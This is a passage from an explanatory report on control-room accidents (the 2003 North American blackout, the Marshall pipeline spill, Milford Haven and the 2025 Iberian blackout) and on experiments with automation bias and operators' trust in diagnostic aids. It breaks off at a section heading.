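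There are also few learned controllers in service. Suppose 20 plant units have each run under a learned controller for two years without a serious accident. Even if the true rate were one accident per unit every 13 years, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. If only half of such accidents became public, the chance of seeing none reported would be about the same at a rate of one per unit every seven years. Neither rate would be acceptable at a refinery. The older accidents are therefore still the best guide to what happens in the control room.

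### Silent failure: the blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that it could have been prevented. The blackout started in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland. A program in FirstEnergy's control room checked incoming measurements and raised an alarm when something important changed. That afternoon the program stalled, but the operators' screens stayed on and no message reported the fault.

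| Time | What the software showed | What operators believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarms stop, with no error message | A quiet afternoon | The alarm program has failed |
| 14:27 | No alarm | No line has tripped | A line shared with a neighbouring utility trips and reconnects |
| 15:05 | No alarm | The network is intact | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
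| 15:32–15:41 | No alarm | Callers report trouble that no alarm confirms | Two more 345-kilovolt lines disconnect |
| 15:42 | Still no alarms | Staff begin to realise that the system has failed | Smaller lines are taking on too much load |
| 16:05 | Rapid changes across the grid | It is too late to contain the problem | A fourth major line trips and the cascade spreads |

Operators cannot tell from silence alone whether an alarm system has failed or has nothing to report. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility telephoned FirstEnergy about an event on the line they shared, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and did not know about it. Technicians restarted the failed computers at 15:08 and saw that they were running, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

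MISO, the regional coordinator, should also have noticed the problem, but its state estimator, which covered Ohio's grid, was of little use for most of the time between 12:15 and 15:41. Shortly after noon, the estimator gave a bad result because its data left out the loss of one line. An analyst corrected this but forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on. By the time staff noticed this, the data was also missing the loss of another line, and the estimator failed again.

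The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators found FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The utility had an hour between the first tree contact and the cascade. But few operators would cut power to a large part of a city when their alarm screen showed no problem.

The blackout cannot be blamed on one program alone. BTW Media, reviewing the official chronology, points out that the alarms failed well before the first of these lines did, and that planning, maintenance and coordination had also failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause at all, because people and organisations had made the decisions that left the grid exposed. That is a sound way to assign responsibility, but the silent fault is no less important to anyone designing a control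 room, because an alarm at 15:05 would have given the operators an hour to act.

A learned model that relied on the alarm log would have missed the line outages, just as the operators did. One that read the raw measurements might have detected them, but so could a simple rule that compared line flows with the list of alarms. A simpler remedy is for the alarm program to send a test signal every minute to a separate timer, which sounds a buzzer if the signal stops. A similar check on the age of the data could have caught the frozen readings that misled TenneT in 2019.

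A language-model assistant could have made matters worse. If an operator had asked it whether any line had tripped, it might have searched the log, found nothing and replied that none had. FirstEnergy's operator, who had also seen no record of a trip, told the neighbouring utility much the same thing.

### A plausible wrong explanation: Marshall, 2010

Controllers in Edmonton, Canada, operated Enbridge's Line 6B, which carried crude oil through Michigan. On the evening of 25 July 2010, they were stopping the line for a planned ten-hour shutdown when a corroded section near Marshall split open.

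The controllers could explain the alarms that followed as column separation, a gap in the liquid that can form when pressure in a pipeline falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour. After a restart, more oil enters the pipe than leaves it until the gap has filled. A rupture causes the same imbalance.

| Time (Eastern) | What the software showed | What controllers believed | What was happening |
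|---|---|---|---|
| 17:58, 25 July | Several alarms; the Marshall pump station shuts down automatically | The planned shutdown has upset the readings | The pipe has ruptured |
| Overnight | An idle line at low pressure | Nothing needs doing before the restart | Oil drains out; a new shift takes over |
| 04:00, 26 July | Leak-detection alarms soon after the restart | A gap needs more oil to fill it | Pumps force oil out of the break for about an hour |
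| 07:10 | The same pattern | The gap has still not filled | Pumps run for at least another 45 minutes |
| 11:17 | An outside caller reports oil | There is a leak | Oil has been escaping for over 17 hours |

NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official American investigation, puts the spill at about 843,000 gallons (3,200 cubic metres) and attributes roughly four-fifths of it to the two restarts. The leak-detection software had therefore raised the right alarm before most of the oil escaped, but the analyst in charge of the software told the controllers that column separation explained the alarm.

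Enbridge controllers in the same city had made this mistake in 1991. They blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour, according to investigators' findings recounted in The Tyee (2012). Enbridge then introduced a ten-minute limit on running a line in such conditions. At Marshall, the controllers exceeded the limit twice. A regional manager who knew the rule's history approved a third restart, but the telephone call prevented it.

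Each shift had some reason to accept the explanation it inherited. PHMSA (2012), the American pipeline regulator, notes that the new shift had different controllers, supervisors and support staff. They knew about the planned shutdown but had not been watching when the pressure dropped. The NTSB attributes the long release to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, and one controller's error would not explain a mistake that lasted through several shifts.

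The controllers could have checked the explanation with arithmetic. A gap in the oil has a limited size, and once it is full the imbalance should end. The controllers could not know how much had leaked, but they had readings of how much they had pumped in and how much had come out. They could have calculated how long a gap would have to be to hold the difference, and asked whether the pipeline had room for one. The oil lost during the two restarts would have filled nearly six kilometres of completely empty pipe.

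It is less clear that a learned model would have helped. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 such imbalances after a restart come from column separation (gaps in the liquid) and one comes from a rupture. Suppose also that the readings on the screen are ten times as likely with a rupture as with column separation. The chance of a rupture is still only about 1 per cent. A model that has to name the most likely cause will choose column separation, which will be right about 99 times out of 100 but will miss the rupture.

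That is the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep pumping. The clean-up at Marshall had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB finished its report. A 1 per cent chance of such a bill is an expected cost of about $7.7 million, probably far more than the cost of delaying the oil while someone inspects the line. A model could help if it gave the controllers that probability and the company had already decided that 1 per cent was enough to stop the pumps. The ten-minute limit was a cruder rule of this kind, and people who were confident in their explanation set it aside.

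A language model could also have strengthened the false belief. In the Marshall accident, a controller might naturally have asked how much more oil was needed to fill the gap. That question rested on a false premise, as did some of the questions in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests. If a model had calculated an answer, the controllers would have had another reason to pump.

### Overload: Milford Haven, 1994

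On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff tried to keep running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. During the recovery, a valve that should have drained liquid from one of the unit's columns stayed shut.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that the control system showed this valve as open. The operators therefore believed liquid was moving on to the next vessel, but the pumps were filling the column. Once it was full, liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare's pipes, which could not handle that much.

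In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At 13:23, about five hours after the storm, a pipe at the flare drum broke. Around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

Suppose each operator needed ten seconds to read an alarm and decide whether it mattered. Together they could have handled 12 alarms a minute, but 25 a minute were arriving. After 11 minutes, more than 140 alarms would have been unread, and the operators would have had no time to control the plant.

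Engineers call this an alarm flood, a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can assess them. Two widely used guides now quantify it: EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both appeared after the explosion, so they can be used to measure how far the alarm system was from later good practice, but not to determine whether Texaco broke a rule.

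| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Acceptable average for one operator in steady conditions, in both guides | About 1 |
| Most that one operator can manage on average, in ISA-18.2 | About 2 |
| Start of an alarm flood, in ISA-18.2 | More than 10 |
| Definitely excessive after a plant upset, in EEMUA 191 | More than 100 |
| Milford Haven's final minutes | 250 |

Even if the two operators had split the alarms equally, each would have faced 125 in ten minutes.

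Besides the number of alarms, HSE criticises screens that gave no proper overview of the process. Operators had to compare separate displays to work out that liquid was entering the column and none was leaving. A single display of the flows in and out would have contradicted the false valve signal. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed properly, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

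The case for AI is strongest here, because learned models can quickly sort many related signals. A model might have grouped the alarms by probable cause and listed the column's rising level first. But it would have received the same false valve signal as the operators. Unless it compared that signal with the flows, it might have treated the column's high level as the faulty reading.

Filtering alone would not have been enough either. A filter that hid 95 per cent of the alarms would still have left about 14 in 11 minutes, just over the ISA-18.2 threshold for a flood. If it had hidden the column's alarm, the operators would have been worse off than with no filter. Engineers can remove many needless alarms in advance by conventional means, such as deleting duplicates and switching off alarms for equipment that is out of service. They have time to check those changes, but nobody has time to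 look for errors made by a model that filters alarms during an emergency.

### Speed: the Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), based on an investigation by 49 experts, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

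Grid voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the network in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control it locally. They can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Heavily loaded lines also absorb reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when the flow on them drops.

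| Time | What the control room saw | What operators believed or did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage swing rapidly, with some voltages low | Stopping the swings comes first; they reconnect lines, cut exports and disconnect reactors | Each of these steps tends to raise the voltage |
| 12:19 | A second, slower swing | They repeat the measures | Lines carry less power |
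| 12:22 | Voltages rise but stay within limits | They start to reconnect reactors and ask for another power station | The station needs 90 minutes to start |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages climb again | The limits still hold | Large wind and solar plants reduce output and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | No time for a considered response | The grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
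| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | More plants disconnect | No time | Another 1,655 megawatts go |
| 12:33:24 | Total collapse | No time | The last link to France has opened |

The collapse was complete 84 seconds after the final rise in voltage began and 27 seconds after the transformer tripped. According to a section of the final report reproduced in the Spanish blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds. The official scale for grid incidents counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

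The collapse was self-reinforcing. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When high voltage disconnected a plant, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose further, which disconnected more plants. Suppose each extra kilovolt disconnects enough plants to raise the voltage by another 0.8 kilovolts. An initial rise of 1 kilovolt then grows to 5. If each kilovolt adds 1.2 instead, the voltage keeps rising until something interrupts the cycle.

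The Spanish grid had little margin before that loop began. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. Others were set to disconnect below the required level. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that plants were disconnecting while the grid voltage was still under 435 kilovolts.

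About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and, according to ENTSO-E, could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down, which was a reasonable response to the problem on their screens. The measures against the swings followed an agreed procedure and worked, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that they also made the high voltage worse. The final cascade was too fast for anyone to stop, but operators had used up part of their margin in the half-hour before it.

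Opinions differ on who was most at fault. REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, defends the operator's measures as necessary and puts much of the blame on power stations that did not control voltage as they should have. ENTSO-E also found that some stations fell short, but it listed manually operated reactors and the narrow margin among the causes. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened investigations into both REE and the large generating companies.

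Some of the automation worked against the operators. As generation disappeared, frequency fell and automatic schemes cut off customers, as designed. Cutting off customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but here it also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up again. Bialek adds that blocking these schemes would not have prevented the blackout.

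An AI adviser that needed approval would have been useless in the last 27 seconds. Automatic control might have helped, but it did not have to use AI. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, and that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in the panel's simulations. In France, about half of the reactors can already connect by themselves when voltage rises quickly, which needs only fixed logic. A learned controller would have had no earlier European blackout of this kind to train on, so engineers would have had to rely on a simulator to reproduce one correctly.

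A learned model might have been more useful earlier in the day. REE later found faint signs of the faster swing in its records starting at 10:30, an hour and a half before the swing became serious. A monitoring tool might have detected these signs and traced them to the solar plant in Badajoz where REE found the swing at its strongest. It would also have had to avoid raising alarms about the harmless swings that large grids routinely produce, or operators would soon have stopped paying attention to it. A warning about the swing alone could have led operators to take the same measures sooner. To prevent the blackout, the tool would also have had to predict how those measures would affect the voltage, while every reading on the operators' screens was still within its limits.

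## Does AI advice help operators, and do they notice when it is wrong?

In simulated control rooms, people who get good advice from software usually deal with faults faster and make fewer mistakes. But the first time the software gives them a wrong diagnosis, between a fifth and three-quarters of them act on it, depending on the experiment. Some do so just after looking at the readings that contradict it. Nearly all the participants were students who had used the system for a few hours, so the figures are a poor guide to how often licensed operators would make the same mistake.

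### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works. A refinery operator is complacent if they stop looking at the level in a column because the high-level alarm has always sounded in time. Automation bias means making a decision by accepting the software's answer instead of working through the evidence.

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, links both to attention. An operator with several jobs has to choose what to watch. Each time the software is right, checking it seems less worthwhile, and the operator gives more attention to work that no software is doing. This fits the review's finding that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

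Some reluctance to check AI advice is reasonable. Suppose software gets one diagnosis in 200 wrong, and checking a diagnosis takes 30 seconds. An operator who checks them all spends an average of 100 minutes for each error caught. That time is well spent if the error would have wrecked a compressor, but an operator who has made 150 checks and found nothing has not yet seen any benefit from checking.

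The resulting mistakes are either commission errors or omission errors. An operator makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, for example by cutting the fuel because software wrongly reports that a furnace is too hot. An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no warning, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. Omission errors can be harder to prevent because the operator has no diagnosis to check.

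### The formaldehyde plant experiment

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues asked volunteers to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The simulator had 80 alarms of varying importance, along with irrelevant ones that participants had to ignore. Everyone had step-by-step procedures on screen, and one group also had advice from an AI system.

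Mietkiewicz and colleagues report 48 volunteers, 23 without the AI and 25 with it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same experiment and gives the total as 47, although its two groups also add up to 48.

The AI system had two main parts. The first was a probability model that the researchers built largely from the plant's physical equations. It identified the likely fault, predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, and compared the possible actions:

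value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

An explosion in the methanol tank, for instance, counted as a loss of about $1 million. This model recommended ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A program trained by reinforcement learning then picked an exact figure, such as 5.6. If that figure fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range, so the program could refine the physics-based advice but not override it.

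Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

| Scenario | What fails | What the participant has to do | Effect of the AI on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic control of the nitrogen that maintains pressure in the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster |
| 2 | The tank's main nitrogen supply | Switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime | Faster |
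| 3 | Temperature control in the heat-recovery section | Call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague makes the repair | No significant difference |

The results showing that AI advice saved time come from 21 people in each group. Abbas and colleagues also found that, averaged over the scenarios, the AI group had fewer alarms and chose settings closer to those in the operating manual. But the two groups did about equally well at preventing accidents, which the researchers judged by whether the plant ended up safe, shut down, overheated or with air in the methanol tank.

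The AI system also helped least when participants were busiest. In the third scenario, when many alarms arrived together, the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose, although Abbas and colleagues suggest that such a system would be particularly useful in that situation. Participants had to keep up with both the reactor and advice that kept changing. The researchers say the software could act by itself in such situations, or people could handle them without trying to follow its recommendations exactly, but the experiment didn't test either option.

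The papers also disagree about which group did better overall. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), rates the group without AI higher, while the journal version rates the AI group higher. The journal version fits the other results better, because the rating depended on how quickly people cleared the alarm. The fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". About half the participants will therefore be rated "poor" however well they all perform, so the rating can only compare the groups, not show whether either was good enough.

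### Did the AI reduce workload?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on six aspects of workload. The AI group reported less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other five aspects, including mental demand and effort, or on the overall score.

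The researchers also point to a lower heart rate in the AI group, measured with smartwatches on 14 people without AI and 17 with it. The difference was right at the usual threshold for significance in one statistical test and not significant in another. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group's skin conductance was higher, which often indicates more stress. It seems fair to say that the advice made the work less frustrating, but not that it reduced the workload.

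An experiment with an older kind of software provides somewhat better evidence. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a rule-based tool for finding the right procedure when something goes wrong in a nuclear plant. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, errors and decision time both fell by 25 per cent, and participants reported less mental workload. The tool narrowed a long list of procedures to the relevant ones, whereas the formaldehyde system added something else to monitor.

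### Did they understand the plant better?

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that the AI increased it, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that the AI may have reduced it. Both teams analysed the same experiment, so the difference must come from how they measured awareness or how they interpreted the results.

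Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. Participants rated their own understanding after each scenario, using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). During the scenario, they also answered questions about what was happening and what would come next, using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). SART scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On SPAM, the AI group scored significantly lower overall and on the questions about monitoring and intervention, but not on those about planning.

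Self-ratings are the weaker evidence, because a person who has missed something doesn't know that they missed it. There is also some doubt about how to read the SART scores. The standard formula is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand here means how much attention the situation requires, and supply means how much the person has to give. Abbas and colleagues print a formula in which understanding *equals* demand minus supply, which is probably a misprint. If they did calculate it that way, a lower score would be a good sign, because it would mean that participants had more attention to spare.

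The detailed results in Abbas and colleagues' paper do not support its abstract. The AI group scored lower on both measures, and the researchers acknowledge in their discussion a possible loss of awareness. The paper's positive findings are correlations across participants. Those who followed the advice more closely, or found it easier to understand, tended to have higher SPAM scores. This does not show that the AI raised anyone's awareness, because alert people may have been better both at following advice and at answering questions.

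The most likely reason for the loss is that participants with AI looked at less of the plant. Eye-tracking showed that they focused more on the advice box than on the written procedures, and they opened fewer of the screens that show individual sections. Someone who works through a procedure is slower but sees more readings along the way. Another possible explanation is that the AI group had fewer alarms, so there may have been less for them to notice. People who had more alarms tended to score higher on SPAM.

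The experiment could not show whether lower awareness does any harm, because the researchers treated the AI's advice as the best available and introduced no lasting errors into it. In the second scenario, the system first identified the wrong part as the cause, but it corrected this about ten seconds later. Researchers have to make the aid fail on purpose to test what happens when its advice stays wrong.

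### Making the aid fail

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has repeatedly studied this question with a simulator called AutoCAMS. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a part fails, the participant has to find the cause, order the right repair and keep conditions stable until the repair is finished. Participants also have two small side tasks, one of which is recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

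An aid normally raises the alarm and names the cause. It uses no machine learning, and the researchers decide in advance when it will be wrong. Participants can check its diagnosis against tank levels and flow rates, but they must click to see each reading, which disappears after ten seconds. The researchers therefore have a record of everything each person looked at before deciding.

The main results come from two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) and a smaller one in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008).

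| Experiment | Participants' experience of failures | How the aid failed | Participants who made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | None | Wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | None | Wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | One earlier wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 (5%) |
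| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms, but no wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 74% |
| Bahner and colleagues | None | Missed alarm | 80% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms in training | Missed alarm | 18% |

In all three experiments, the researchers had warned participants that the aid could fail and told them to check it, but this was evidently not enough.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

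For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second group's aid gave a diagnosis, the third's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth's carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. Over about two hours, the three aided groups received 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

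The aid helped students when it was right. Aided students ordered the correct repair first time in almost every case, compared with about 91 per cent for those without an aid, and they reported less workload. The group with the most automation was fastest, identifying faults in about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other aided groups.

On the last fault, 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong, so it was not especially difficult. With so few people, a repeat with similar students could plausibly find that anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent of those aided accept the wrong diagnosis.

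Even so, the aid reduced the total number of mistakes. A student without it would make about 1.7 mistakes over the 19 faults. Students with the aid made almost none on the first 18 and averaged 0.4 on the last, about a quarter as many in all. If people kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, they would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are in a refinery. It also doesn't account for how a shared aid could make operators' mistakes more alike. People working without an aid tend to make different mistakes at different times, but if every control room used the same one, many operators could make the same mistake when the software misread conditions.

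An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), with 24 participants, found a lower rate, which Manzey and colleagues put at 21 per cent. Participants who had met occasional wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards. Most of those who followed the wrong advice had not checked it fully, which supports the idea that complacency leads to commission errors.

### Looking without seeing

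Click records from Manzey and colleagues' first experiment suggest that explanation is incomplete. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error.

Students who caught the error spent noticeably more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual. They still checked the readings but had apparently stopped taking them in.

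Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation in their second experiment, with 88 engineering students. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without making all the necessary checks. Of the five who made every check, four could not correctly recall the readings. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the screen had shown a much lower one. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

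Only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. Four cases of looking at readings without taking them in are few, but together with the first experiment they suggest that a log of the screens an operator opened is weak evidence that the operator checked the advice.

Checking also became less complete when it took more effort. In the first experiment, students made 98 per cent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91 per cent when they also had to try an action and see how the system responded. The group whose aid carried out the repairs was most likely to skip these active tests. This matters in plants because operators often cannot distinguish between two faults from a reading alone. They may have to move a valve slightly to find out whether the valve or its sensor has failed.

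### When the alarm does not sound

Bahner and colleagues studied both kinds of error in one experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. During training, half the students encountered two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. The rest were only told that this could happen.

In the test, the aid detected the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of those who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent failed to react before conditions became extremely critical, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met missed alarms in training. The trained group had looked around more during quiet periods, making 19 clicks a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 per cent of the untrained group failed to react in time, against 18 per cent of the trained group, apparently because the first miss had taught them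 about as much as the training.

They did not apply what they had learned to the aid's diagnoses. By the last fault, everyone had experienced at least two missed alarms, yet 74 per cent accepted a wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it.

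The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools. That is sensible if the two fail independently, but it would be a mistake if both relied on the same faulty sensor, because a missed alarm would then be a good reason to doubt the next diagnosis.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong and missing advice on people running a simulated process. For several trials, a perfect aid made participants faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Then one group received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. Both failures undid some of the gains. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which slowed people down but made them only modestly less accurate.

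Missing advice is less harmful than wrong advice mainly when the operator already knows there is a decision to make. Wickens and colleagues studied help with a diagnosis, and a person who knows something is wrong can still work out the cause without help. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the missing alarm looked like normal operation, and most of the untrained students did nothing.

### How long the lesson lasts

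In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust in it fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust had returned, they went on making 97 per cent of the necessary checks, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen a failure.

At the end of the session, two of the 44 students with this experience accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. The result is encouraging, but it would not have been statistically significant if two of the nine had noticed the error. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), reports on the same 88 people, so it is not independent confirmation.

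Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their conclusion is compatible with these experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", because a warning alone did little and experiencing a failure reduced the errors without eliminating them.

Among students with no experience of failure, three of the 22 who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with six of the 22 who had seen only five. The usual account of complacency, in which trust builds up with each correct answer, predicts the opposite. The difference was not significant and may be chance, but the experiment does not support the idea that complacency grows steadily over a couple of hours. It cannot show what happens over a year.

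### When software does more of the work

A plant could try to limit these errors by giving the software less to do. The best test of this is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), which pooled 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the software was right, but they performed worse when it failed, and they were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once the software moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

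Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this pattern to felling a tree, where a taller tree falls harder. In one example, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported only whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, while the other also recommended what to do. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids improved decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often following the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Pilots' decisions suffered more with the aid that recommended actions.

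The pattern does not always hold. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, five of the 14 students with the most automation accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups, though groups of 14 are too small to settle the matter. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people checked more carefully when the aid would act by itself unless they stopped it. But that aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so participants gained nothing by deciding quickly and may have used the wait to check.

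### Losing the skill to take over

Operators also lose practice when software does the work every day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on process plants. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to take over when the automation cannot cope. Those moments are likely to be the hardest, so the operator needs more skill than before but has had less chance to maintain it.

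Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may hide the problem, because they can rely for years on experience they gained by doing the job themselves. Their successors will have learned mainly by watching. A company could therefore automate a unit, see several successful manual takeovers and conclude that manual control is a sound fallback, even though it depends on operators who are about to retire.

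Operators of the butadiene column at Yokkaichi used to set two valves about 50 to 70 times in a 12-hour shift. A learned policy now controls the column, and a new operator might go for months without adjusting those valves. Yokogawa has not reported any loss of skill at the plant.

Manzey and colleagues found a small effect of this kind after only two hours. In the last part of their first experiment, all the students worked without an aid. Those whose aid had only given diagnoses or suggested actions were better at keeping conditions stable than they had been at the start. Those whose aid had also carried out the actions were slightly worse. The students' ability to diagnose faults did not decline in any group.

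The skill that students failed to develop was therefore the one they had stopped practising. This is weak evidence about experienced operators, who start with much more skill but may also go much longer without using it. But it suggests that software that only diagnoses faults threatens manual skill less than software that also moves the valves.

### When people reject good advice

Operators can also trust software too little, as the controllers at Marshall did when they explained away correct leak alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this neglect of useful automation "disuse" and say false alarms are a common cause. These often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

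Suppose a pipeline has a leak on one day in 1,000. Its software detects 95 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other days. In 1,000 days, the controllers will get about 20 false alarms and one real one. A controller who dismisses every alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21, and may conclude from experience that the software should be ignored.

Operators may also use or ignore automation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In slides published by the National Academies, Wickens notes that people sometimes ignore automation they trust because they enjoy doing the task themselves. They may also use automation they distrust because they are too busy to do without it or because their employer requires it. A company therefore cannot find out how much operators depend on its software just by asking whether they trust it.

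In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with industry tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI's suggestions, a hint that experience matters. One of them largely ignored the AI, took longer to recover and failed to keep the plant safe, yet afterwards rated the AI as trustworthy. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this participant believed the advice would have led to a better result, but that is a guess about one person. In general, participants who departed further from the AI's settings took longer to bring the plant back to normal.

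The researchers had good reason to regard the AI's settings as correct in the simulator, but an operator in a real plant may reject a setting because a pump is vibrating or a maintenance crew is standing beside the valve, and the software may have no data on either. A company should therefore not conclude from the simulator results that departures from AI advice are mistakes.

The AutoCAMS experiments probably understate how often people reject good advice, because the aid was almost always right and the students had no established working habits to defend. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, aided students diagnosed almost all the ordinary faults correctly, so they must rarely have rejected a correct diagnosis from the aid. Veteran operators with a noisy alarm system might reject good advice far more often.

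### From students to licensed operators

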